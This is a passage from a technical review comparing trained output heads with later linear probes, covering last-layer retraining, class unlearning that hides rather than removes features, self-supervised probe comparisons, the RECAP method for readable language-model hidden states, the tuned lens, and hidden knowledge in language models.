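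Ye and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks whose representation has fewer dimensions than the input. If the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut, the error after last-layer retraining ends up at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the lowest possible error, or less than double. If the core feature is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error that can grow with the same ratio, so the retrained network can be far from optimal.

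They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping some of the labels, which makes the bird a less reliable guide to the label. The test labels were all correct. For comparison, they also fitted a new linear head to the original ImageNet encoder, which had not been trained on Waterbirds.

| Flipped labels | New head, ImageNet encoder | New head, encoder trained on Waterbirds | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
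| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | +1.8 points |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | −2.2 points |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | −5.5 points |

The training became harmful once the bird predicted the label slightly less reliably than the background, which indicated the wrong label in 5% of the training images.

In the first row, training on the birds added less than two points to what a linear head already achieved with the ImageNet features. These figures are for the worse of two groups, defined by background, so they aren't comparable with the 92.9% above. The probe's success in the original Waterbirds result is therefore good evidence that the final encoder represents the birds, but poor evidence that it learned to do so from images full of misleading backgrounds. Pretraining cannot fully explain the findings, though, because networks without it gave similar results on the two-part images.

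The method in *Freeze then Train* protects some of the pretrained features. It selects the main directions of variation in the pretrained representation without using labels, freezes them as a quarter of the new representation, and trains the rest. With 10% of the labels flipped, this raised worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 92.4%. That is still slightly below the 93.1% of the untouched ImageNet features, so at this noise level the method helps mostly by preventing damage to what was already there.

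### Training a network to forget a class

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained network with less computation than training a new one would take. Reasons for doing this include privacy law, copyright and safety. In class unlearning, the data to remove are all the images of one or more classes. The usual test measures the accuracy of the network's output, which should be close to 0% on the forgotten classes and about the same as before on the others.

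Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied several such methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They made the network forget each of the ten classes in turn, starting from the original network each time, and averaged the results. One method, random-label, gives the unwanted images random labels from the other classes and continues training. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.98% to 0.00%, while accuracy on the other nine classes was 92.93%. But a new linear probe, fitted with labels for all ten classes, correctly classified 92.49% of the forgotten class's test images, compared with 94.02% on the original network.

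The 0.00% accuracy is weak evidence about the representation because it is measured only on images of the forgotten class. Any head that never predicts that class scores zero, and a very low bias for the class would be enough to cause this, whatever the encoder does. In the earlier two-class example, accuracy far below chance was evidence of information in the representation because the head was using both labels.

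To find out what had happened to the head, Gao and colleagues measured how well its weights line up with the representation. Let $w_k$ be the head's row of weights for class $k$, $\mu_k$ the average representation of that class's images, and $\mu_G$ the average of all the class means. Their measure is the distance between two directions:

$$d_k = \left\| \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\|\mu_k-\mu_G\|} \right\| = \sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

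where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the row points straight at its class, 1.41 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. After long training it is usually small. This is part of a pattern known as neural collapse, in which the images of each class cluster tightly around their mean and each row of the head points towards its own cluster.

A second measure, which does not use the head, is how often an image's representation is closest to the mean representation of its correct class.

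After unlearning, $d_k$ had risen for the forgotten class and stayed low for the others. With random-label unlearning, the nearest-mean rule still classified 80.25% of the forgotten images correctly. The forgotten class's cluster was largely intact, but the head's row for that class no longer pointed at it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this from NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forgotten class while keeping it low on the rest. Assuming full neural collapse and a fixed encoder, Gao and colleagues derive that the best row for the forgotten class points in exactly the opposite direction from that class's mean, so $d_k = 2$.

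They also ran each method on the head alone, with the encoder frozen. All seven methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other classes between 93.1% and 94.5%. The frozen encoder must still contain everything it did before, so the usual test does not distinguish such a network from one that has really forgotten the class.

### Putting back the old output weights

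If only the head has changed, anyone with a copy of the old head can easily undo the change. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, study this in an artificial network small enough to trace every feature. Each input lists 16 features, each present with probability one in ten. The encoder compresses the list into four numbers. A linear output layer then estimates all 16 values from those numbers, and a final step sets negative estimates to zero.

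The researchers trained this network to keep its output for one feature, B, close to zero. When they froze the encoder during this training, putting back B's old output weights and bias necessarily restored the original function exactly, because nothing else that affects B's output had changed.

Restoring only the old bias also worked surprisingly well, raising the AUROC of B's output after suppression from 0.505 to 0.815 in 100 networks. Suppression had pushed almost all of B's scores below zero, where the final step makes them equal, and the higher bias lifted the largest scores back above zero. A bias adds the same amount to every score, so it can help only if the new weights still tend to score inputs with B higher than inputs without it.

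As a control, Samanta and colleagues replaced the negative scores with their absolute values instead of changing the bias. This also made the output for B much larger, but mostly on the wrong inputs, and the AUROC was 0.159. Showing that a suppressed output has recovered therefore requires testing it on inputs that lack the feature, as well as checking that it becomes active again.

When the encoder trained along with the output layer, however, the old bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A probe made of decision trees still reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, but adding a little noise reduced it to 0.502. So B was almost, but not entirely, gone from the representation.

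The penalty on B's output was not needed for this. The researchers took networks in which they had already suppressed B with a frozen encoder, and trained them further on the other 15 outputs only. The size of B's contribution to the representation fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, it stayed at 0.2. In this data B is unrelated to the other features, so within the four shared numbers it only interferes with reconstructing them. If $v$ is B's contribution, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B and $n$ the number of outputs, the loss on the other outputs is, under simplifying assumptions,

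$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^\top H v$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how strongly those outputs respond to each direction in the representation. Training shrinks $v$ in every direction to which they respond.

By contrast, classes of photographs share features, as in the continual-learning experiments, so an encoder probably keeps much of what identifies a forgotten class because the same features help identify the remaining classes.

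### A network that never saw the class

Gao and colleagues could check this because they had also trained networks from scratch on only nine classes. Researchers regard such a network as the gold standard of unlearning, since images it never saw cannot have influenced it. Its output scored 0.00% on the missing class, while a linear probe fitted to its features with all ten classes scored 77.35%.

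Given that figure, most of the 92.49% would be there even if the network had never seen the class. The encoder has features that it learned from other classes, and the probe learns to combine them from its own labelled images of the missing one. A method that is supposed to undo the effect of training on the class should therefore be judged by how far its probe score exceeds the retrained network's, not by whether it reaches zero. Hess and colleagues used the same logic when they compared a continual learner with one that had skipped a task.

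The table gives the excess in two experiments. The second uses a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet and removes 20 of the dataset's 200 classes at once. The retrained network's probe score in that experiment was 30.36%.

| Network | How it unlearns | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | CIFAR-10: excess | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It does not | 94.02% | +16.67 | +35.72 |
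| SalUn | Random labels, but changes only the weights that matter most for the class | 92.57% | +15.22 | +26.16 |
| Random-label | Random labels | 92.49% | +15.14 | +27.46 |
| UNSIR | Trains on noise that damages the class, then repairs the others | 85.29% | +7.94 | +30.74 |
| SCRUB | Imitates the original on other classes and departs from it on this one | 74.79% | −2.56 | +26.54 |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the class and lowers it on the others | 67.09% | −10.26 | +24.32 |

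On CIFAR-10, training on the class raises the probe's score by 16.67 points. Random-label unlearning leaves 15.14 of those points, or 91%, which supports the criticism that it mostly hides the class. UNSIR leaves about half. SCRUB is indistinguishable from retraining on this measure because its probe scores had a standard deviation of eight points across the ten classes.

The choice of comparison matters most for NegGrad+. Its 67.09% looks like a failure if the target is zero, but it is ten points below the retrained network's score, which means that the encoder separates the class less well than one that never saw it. This could be the result of damage to the representation. It also does not prove that every trace of the class has gone, since damage to general features could mask some that remain. On Tiny-ImageNet the same method left an excess of 24 points, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak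 evidence about the method in general.

Gao and colleagues count a score below the retrained network's as an improvement. They propose changing the unlearning methods to fix each row of the head to its class mean, so that the forgetting has to happen in the encoder. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered the probe's CIFAR-10 score to 31.16%, although the network's own output was still correct for 12.91% of the forgotten images. Whether a lower score is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants their photographs removed wants the network that would have existed without them, and a score of 31% is far from that network's. If the aim is to make a network useless for recognising a dangerous object, 31% is better than 77%, and retraining would not be enough.

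The retrained network is not always a useful reference. When the researchers removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe scored 85.20% on the retrained network and 75.00% on the original. One possible reason is that the score counts only images of the missing class, so a probe that assigns that label too readily gains on those images and loses very little on the other 99 classes. In another experiment, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet had a probe score for one CIFAR-10 class of 98.17% after training on all ten classes and 97.71% after training on nine. The pretraining supplied nearly everything the probe used, leaving about half a point to distinguish a good unlearning method from a useless one.

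### Ten retrained networks

Retraining twice gives two different networks, so a single retrained network is an uncertain reference. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks without one class of CIFAR-10, and an eleventh as a check. Their probe scored 45.14% on the missing class for a retrained network, far below the 77.35% in the other study, even though both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained the probe for only ten epochs with a small learning rate, while the other study averaged its score over all ten classes. A retrained network's score is therefore a suitable reference only if it comes from the same training recipe and the same probe as the score it is compared with.

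In this study, SCRUB again matched retraining, with a probe score of 46.02%. Four other methods reduced the output score to 0.02% or less, but their probe scores exceeded the retrained model's by 38 points for POUR-P, 30 for Amnesiac, and 25 each for SSD and POUR-D. The two POUR methods were designed to change the representation and not just the output.

A short construction in the paper shows why no test of the output could have settled this. Suppose a retrained network's head has weights $W$, and $z$ is a nonzero vector with $Wz = 0$. Adding $z$ to the representation $h$ of every image of the missing class leaves the scores unchanged, because $W(h+z) = Wh$, but a linear probe with some weight along $z$ can detect the shift. If the head has ten rows of 4,096 weights, there are at least 4,086 linearly independent choices of $z$.

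Yong and colleagues also compared whole representations using CKA, which takes the dot products between all pairs of images in one representation and measures how well they agree with those in another, on a scale up to 1. On images of the missing class, retrained networks had an average similarity of 0.80 to each other. SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52, well outside the range among retrained networks, even though its probe score had matched theirs. Five related measures also showed a difference. But CKA does not show what differs. UNSIR had the lowest similarity, 0.02, in a run that left the network with only 27.55% accuracy on the other nine classes.

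Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on five images of the missing class and counted the passes until each recognised 90% of that class's test images:

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
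| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than the retrained networks and lost less accuracy elsewhere, which is consistent with their higher probe scores. SCRUB also recovered quickly, but this is weak evidence that it kept the features, because it got every other class wrong and may have been giving the new label to almost everything. Amnesiac's result is harder to explain, because its probe score was 30 points above the retrained network's but it never relearned the class in the time allowed. The probe was trained on labels for the whole class, while fine-tuning used five images and started from a head that Amnesiac had trained to avoid the right answer.

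## Heads that cooperate with the encoder, and when they match a later probe

Adversary heads, outdated heads and heads that rely on a shortcut can miss features that a later probe finds. But learning alongside the encoder does not by itself make a head unreliable. In the evenly trained federated network, for example, the head and a new probe scored almost the same. Self-supervised image models allow more direct comparisons, because researchers often train an online probe and sometimes fit a second probe afterwards.

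### Online probes and later ones

Self-supervised methods train an encoder without class labels. Many make two randomly distorted versions of each photograph and train the encoder to give both versions similar vectors. They must also stop the encoder from giving every photograph the same vector. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, pushes the vectors of different photographs apart. VICReg makes every number in the vector vary across photographs and discourages correlations between the numbers. Measuring how well such an encoder separates cats from trucks requires fitting a classifier with labels.

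The SimCLR paper remarks that a linear classifier trained alongside the encoder, behind a stop-gradient, performs about as well as one trained afterwards, but it gives no figures. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* gives figures for ResNet-50 encoders trained with VICReg on ImageNet for 100 epochs. An online probe was trained throughout those epochs, and a new linear probe was trained for another 100 epochs after each encoder was frozen. The encoders differed in the length of the vector that the VICReg loss compares.

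| Length of the compared vector | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online probe | 65.01% | 66.72% | 68.06% | 68.06% | 68.13% |
| Later probe | 65.11% | 66.64% | 67.96% | 68.00% | 68.02% |

The later probe is within 0.11 points of the training-time head in all five cases, and slightly worse in four. Training the later probe took nearly as long as training the encoder, mostly because loading the photographs took so long. Its learning rate also needed a lot of tuning.

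All of these encoders scored between 65% and 69%, so the comparison provides little evidence about weaker ones. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) cover a wider range in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*. They trained ResNet-18 encoders for 400 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. For seven established methods, the online and later probes were at most 0.54 points apart. They also tested their own method, SSLPM, which trains a predictor to fill in hidden entries of a vector from the remaining entries and trains the encoder to make this difficult. The aim is to reduce redundancy, the repetition of information across features.

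| Encoder | Online probe | Later probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, an established method | 80.31% | 80.24% | −0.07 |
| SSLPM, predictor solved by regression | 79.17% | 79.99% | +0.82 |
| SSLPM, one-layer predictor | 76.19% | 76.73% | +0.54 |
| SSLPM, three-layer predictor | 64.27% | 67.93% | +3.66 |
| No reduction of redundancy | 50.81% | 57.78% | +6.97 |

Zollikofer and colleagues say the differences are within the margin of error. This is plausible for most methods but not for the last two rows, because the standard deviation between repeated runs was below one point in each case. The online probe correctly ranked these two encoders as the worst, but made them look worse than the later probe did. The encoder without redundancy reduction was 29.5 points behind Barlow Twins on the online probe and 22.5 points behind on the later one.

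### How far a head falls behind

A simple model shows why a head can keep up with a changing encoder. Suppose that the best weights for the current encoder move a distance $v$ at every training step, always in the same direction. Suppose also that each step of the head's training closes a fraction $k$ of its distance $d$ to the best weights. Then

$$d \leftarrow (1-k)\,d + v, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad d = \frac{v}{k}$$

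The head therefore stays close if the encoder changes slowly or the head learns fast. A frozen head has $k=0$ and falls a further $v$ behind at every step, as the old heads in continual learning did. With an adversary head, training also moves the encoder in a direction that raises the head's loss. A stop-gradient removes that training signal.

Late in training, an encoder usually has few useful changes left to make, so $v$ becomes small and the head can catch up with the best weights. Lowering both the encoder's and the head's learning rates would not be enough, because it reduces $v$ and $k$ alike. Neither study measured how fast the best weights were moving, so this explanation for the close agreement is likely but untested.

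The model may also explain the large gaps in the last two rows. The experiment with direct feedback alignment showed that a head learns slowly from features that vary little between images. If an encoder's features nearly duplicate one another, the differences between them are small, and a head needs many steps to use those differences. A later probe has the same difficulty, but the features don't change while it trains. Zollikofer and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the later probe may also not have reached the best linear classifier.

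These comparisons all use scores from the end of training. Halfway through a run, the encoder may still be changing quickly, so an online score can mislead even if the final one is accurate. A dip in the online score could mean that the encoder has got worse, or only that it has changed and the head has not yet adapted.

Both probes must also predict the same labels and belong to the same family of classifiers. *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* found little difference between online and later linear probes on SimCLR, but a later probe with hidden layers did better. On the best SimCLR encoder trained on a single GPU, the online linear probe scored 65.58% and a nonlinear probe scored 68.5%. That gap comes mostly from the difference in classifier family, though the two scores alone could make online training look responsible. The nonlinear probe also overfitted,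 so its best score did not always come at the end of its training.

### The layer before the projection head

Self-supervised networks pose another problem for such comparisons. They usually have a small network, called a projection head, between the encoder and the loss. The head maps the encoder's representation $h$ to another vector $z = g(h)$ rather than to class scores, and the loss compares these $z$ vectors. After training, researchers normally discard the head and use $h$.

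In the SimCLR experiments, linear probes on $h$ were more than ten points more accurate than those on $z$. The researchers suspected that the projection head discards information about the distortions, because the loss is lower when distorted versions of a photograph get the same vector. To test this, they trained small nonlinear networks to predict what had been done to the image from either $h$ or $z$, each a vector of 2,048 numbers.

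| What to predict | Guessing | From $h$ | From $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or with an edge filter | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation is almost undetectable in $z$, at least for this kind of probe, although it is fairly easy to detect one small network earlier.

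In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) fitted linear probes to successive layers of a ResNet-50 and its three-layer projection head. For self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was up to 30 points higher at the encoder's output than at the end of the projection head. When they trained the same architecture with class labels, accuracy was highest at the last layer, which had been trained to make the classes easy to read.

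The best layer to probe also depends on what the probe predicts. Bordes and colleagues rendered images of 3D objects under a movable spotlight and trained a network, with labels, to predict the object's rotation. Linear probes for rotation did best on the last layer, while probes for the light's position did best three to five layers earlier. In another experiment, they trained a network on 250 ImageNet classes. Probes for those classes did best at the projection head, but probes for classes the network had not seen in training did better on the encoder's output.

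The last layers of a self-supervised network are poor partly because of how the image pairs are chosen. Each pair is usually two distortions of one photograph, a pairing that has little to do with classes. When Bordes and colleagues chose pairs that suited the later task better, the best layer moved towards the end of the network.

For a fair comparison, a head and a probe must therefore read the same layer. If an online probe reads $z$ and a later probe reads $h$, the later one could score tens of points higher even if each were the best classifier in its family. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* keeps the layer fixed by fitting all its probes to the encoder's output before the projection head. It averages the results of the five probes on each encoder and bases its confidence interval on the four encoders. Counting all 20 probes as independent would make the result look more certain than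 it is, because the five probes on one encoder are all affected by that encoder's peculiarities.

### Training a language model to keep words readable

Some heads, unlike online probes, are meant to change the encoder. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) adds linear heads to a language model so that its hidden states keep chosen information in a readable form. The method is called RECAP, for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors".

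The motivation comes from systems that describe a language model's hidden states in words. One network, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into text, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. A good reconstruction is supposed to show that the description is accurate. Dingeto tested this on a released system for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. The change detectably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the specific claims. This test has low sensitivity, so the true share is probably higher, but a description can evidently score well while many of its details are wrong.

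RECAP trains the language model itself, by minimising

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

$\theta$ stands for the language model's weights, $\phi$ for the heads' weights, $h$ for the hidden state at a chosen layer and $y$ for the information to preserve. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, and $w$ sets how much the heads' loss counts. The heads' loss enters the encoder's objective with a plus sign, rather than the minus sign used for an adversary's loss, so the encoder and the heads are both trained to reduce it.

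Dingeto first tried the method on small transformers trained on made-up stories that followed a template. The name, place and object came before the position where the heads read the hidden state, and two other details came after it. In all five runs, new linear probes recovered the chosen earlier details with 100% accuracy, while the next-token loss rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The heads could not decode the later details in any run, because those details were random choices that the model had not yet read. This control shows that the heads did not decode information the model had not received, even though they helped to shape the encoder.

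In the larger test, Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, on 500 million tokens. The heads read the 768 numbers at layer 6. For each of $K$ chosen words, they predicted whether it occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. When one of the words stood eight tokens back, they also predicted which one it was. Dingeto then fitted new linear probes on held-out text and tested them on other held-out text. The AUROC figures below are for word presence.

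| Training | Rise in next-token loss (nats) | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No heads | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 words, $w=1$ | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 words, $w=1$ | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, $w=0.1$ | 0.052 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 words, $w=0.1$, balanced loss | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, $w=1$, balanced loss | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

With the balanced loss, RECAP made 64 words almost perfectly readable, and any drop in performance was indistinguishable from zero across three seeds. Preserving 512 words in 768 numbers clearly reduced performance more. Words the heads had not trained on stayed about as readable as before.

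The new probes were also good at telling a verbalizer's true claims from its false ones, with an AUROC of 0.965 when RECAP was used and 0.823 when it wasn't. After Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with the false words that best preserved the reconstruction score, the AUROC was still 0.952 with RECAP but fell to 0.508 without it. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen 64.

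### A low loss with nothing behind it

Dingeto reports scores only for the new probes, not the heads, because a head could adapt to the model it trains with. The study therefore cannot show how closely cooperative heads and later probes agree, but it includes a case where a head looked much better than it should have.

With 512 words and an ordinary loss, the presence head reached a low training loss, but a new probe could not decode the words. Most of the words were rare, so the head did well by always predicting "absent". For a word that occurs in 1% of passages, that prediction is right 99% of the time. A head that always gives the word a probability of 1% has a loss of about 0.08 bits. This equals the entropy of the label, so the lower bound on the information in the hidden state is zero.

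The gradient suggests why training got stuck there. Let $r$ be the share of passages that contain the word, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean hidden states with and without it. If the head always predicts $r$, the gradient at its weights for that word is

$$r(1-r)\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)$$

For $r = 0.01$, this is about 1% of the difference between the means. The loss also averages over all 512 words, which shrinks each word's share further. An optimiser such as Adam can compensate for small gradients in the head, but in the language model's weights they are added to the much larger gradient of the next-token loss. While the head's weights are near zero, almost no gradient passes through them to the language model.

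Dingeto fixed this by balancing the loss, giving more weight to the cases in which a word is present. When present and absent cases count equally, always predicting "absent" is no longer a good strategy. The gradient becomes about half the difference between the means, which for a word present in 1% of cases is 50 times as large as under the ordinary loss. The balanced loss made all 512 words readable. The runs with 64 words fit the same explanation. At $w=0.1$, the ordinary loss left the words no more readable than in a model without heads, while the balanced loss worked.

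Dingeto's conclusion that only an independent probe can expose this shortcut seems too strong. A constant prediction has an AUROC of 0.5, so measuring the head's own AUROC on held-out text would also have exposed it. It would be a mistake to treat a low training loss as success without comparing it with the loss of a constant guess. If a linear head beats that baseline on held-out text, the information is linearly decodable, no matter how the head and the model adapted to each other. A new probe is still useful because it shows what someone without the original head could recover, and it may find more than the head did.

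### Frozen probes and abandoned heads

One could fit a probe once and keep using it while the model trains further, instead of training heads with the model. Dingeto found that such probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. A probe also failed when moved to a model trained from a different random seed, in all six pairs. The hidden states still contained the information, as they often did in the continual-learning experiments. Dingeto fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from about 7,000 pairs of hidden states, without labels, and this restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probe had lost, so the hidden states had also been stretched or sheared.

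A head that keeps training does not go out of date in this way, but the readability it creates can disappear once training continues without it. Dingeto took the RECAP model with 64 words, removed the heads and trained it for 2,000 more steps on the next-token loss alone. New probes at each checkpoint measured what was readable. The table splits the words into two groups by frequency and gives the AUROC for detecting the presence of the words in each group. The last column gives the accuracy at identifying the word eight tokens back.

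| Steps without heads | Presence, first group | Presence, second group | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 99.1% |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.849 | 32.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 18.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 16.9% |
| Model that never had heads, after 2,000 steps | 0.770 | 0.793 | 13.6% |

Drift cannot explain this decline, because a new probe was trained for each checkpoint. The words had become harder to read with a linear probe, although a nonlinear probe might still have found more. The text used for the extra training does not explain the decline either, since the decline was nearly the same on new text of the original kind.

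The language model probably made little use of the extra readability. Dingeto reports that altering the hidden state at the layer in question barely changed the model's behaviour, so the next-token loss put little pressure on training to preserve what the heads had added. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. After 2,000 steps, the AUROC was 0.849 and 0.900 for the two groups, and the identity probe was still right 89.1% of the time.

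## Language models: what the output says and what a probe recovers

A language model's output layer reads only the final layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt. If someone shows a model a text and then asks who wrote it, information about the text must reach that position through many layers of attention, the operation that lets each position draw on earlier ones. The model can therefore answer wrongly even if the hidden states at the text itself contain everything needed. A probe can bypass most of these layers by reading an earlier one. It also learns what to predict from labelled examples, while the model must infer this from the prompt.

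### Applying the output layer early

One way to compare layers is to use the output layer itself as the reader. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers and named the method the logit lens, after the logits, or scores, that the output layer produces. Each transformer layer adds something to the hidden state,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

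so the final hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

Here LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ holds the output layer's weights. Training fitted those weights to the last layer only. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the layout of the hidden states changes gradually from layer to layer. This is the same problem as drift in continual learning, except that it occurs across depth instead of over time, and their remedy is similar too. The tuned lens first translates each layer's hidden state with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

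$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues measured each lens's bias by averaging its predictions over a large sample of text and computing the KL divergence from the model's own average prediction. The logit lens's bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion weights, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens and a substantially lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. Someone who relied on the logit lens would have underestimated what those layers already contained about the next token.

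The tuned lens is an unusual post-hoc probe because its training target is the model's own final output. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained the lens to minimise the KL divergence between its prediction from an earlier layer and the model's final prediction. If the model will give "Sydney" a probability of 90% as the capital of Australia, a perfect tuned lens also gives "Sydney" 90%. They chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. A good score therefore means that an affine map can recover the model's final prediction from the earlier layer, whether or not that prediction is true.

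The lens can still recover a better answer than the model gives. When a prompt contained examples with wrong labels, the tuned lens's accuracy in three models peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

### What recent studies make of the lens

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominated the early layers instead.

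Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and then refines them, but the guesses may come from the lens instead. If a hidden state held nothing that an affine map could use, the best lens would ignore it and always predict the average distribution of the model's outputs, in which a very common token ranks first. They found that the lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but so would a lens that ignored its input. In a more informative test, they retrained the lens with the weight of the token "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This makes an artefact of the training loss unlikely, but it is still uncertain whether the early layers encode these words as predictions or merely contain little else that the lens can read.

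A probe can also miss something that the output contains. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" and had them write out their reasoning. They trained linear probes on simpler, one-step questions and then looked for the intermediate answer, here Justin Bieber, in the hidden states. In 32% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning included an intermediate answer that the probe did not find. They also used the tuned lens, which they call "training-free", but this is true only in the sense that it needs no task labels.

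The model may have reached its final answer by a shortcut, without using the step it wrote down, as Hong and colleagues suggest, but the failed probe is not strong evidence of this. The model wrote the name, so some hidden state must have determined it, but the probe read only the positions where the subject's name ended.

### Answers that a model can rank but doesn't give

In Billa's small transformers, the output caught up with the probe on the copying task within 100 training steps. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between probe and output that persists in finished models. They call it hidden knowledge, meaning facts a model encodes but does not express in its output.

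A single wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, since another attempt might have been right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore measure knowledge by ranking. For a given question, they form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. If $S$ is any method of scoring answers with the model, then

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

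External scores may use only the model's output probabilities. The three tested are the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the average $K$ is significantly higher with the internal score than with any external score.

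One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones:

| Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 |
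| Linear probe | 8 of 8 |

The full experiment had about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They tested three models on each relation, and the probe beat the best external score in all 12 setups. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. The overall average was 40%, which implies about 49% for Mistral-7B.

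These gaps depend on how one questions the model. Asking "True or false?" was the best external method in every setup, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the experiment tried only three, so a better prompt could narrow the gaps. A better probe could also widen them.

The probe's training data matters even more. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions, mostly ones that the model had answered correctly. They used the model's correct answer as the positive example and an incorrect answer sampled from the model as the negative one. The probe therefore learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when the model had the fact, and it could not have learned from its labels who makes the Volvo B58. This is an advantage over a probe trained directly on the tested facts, but the probe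 could still pick up general signs of a plausible answer. Someone who had never heard of the bus would guess "Volvo Buses" because "Volvo" is in the question. A classifier that gets the question and the answer but no hidden state would show how well such cues alone identify correct answers.

In 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the right one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The practical benefit was smaller than the 40% gap might suggest. Picking the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while picking the one with the highest generation probability gave 22.3%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so the larger obstacle was that the model often didn't generate the right answer in any of its attempts.

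### Judging whether a human wrote a text

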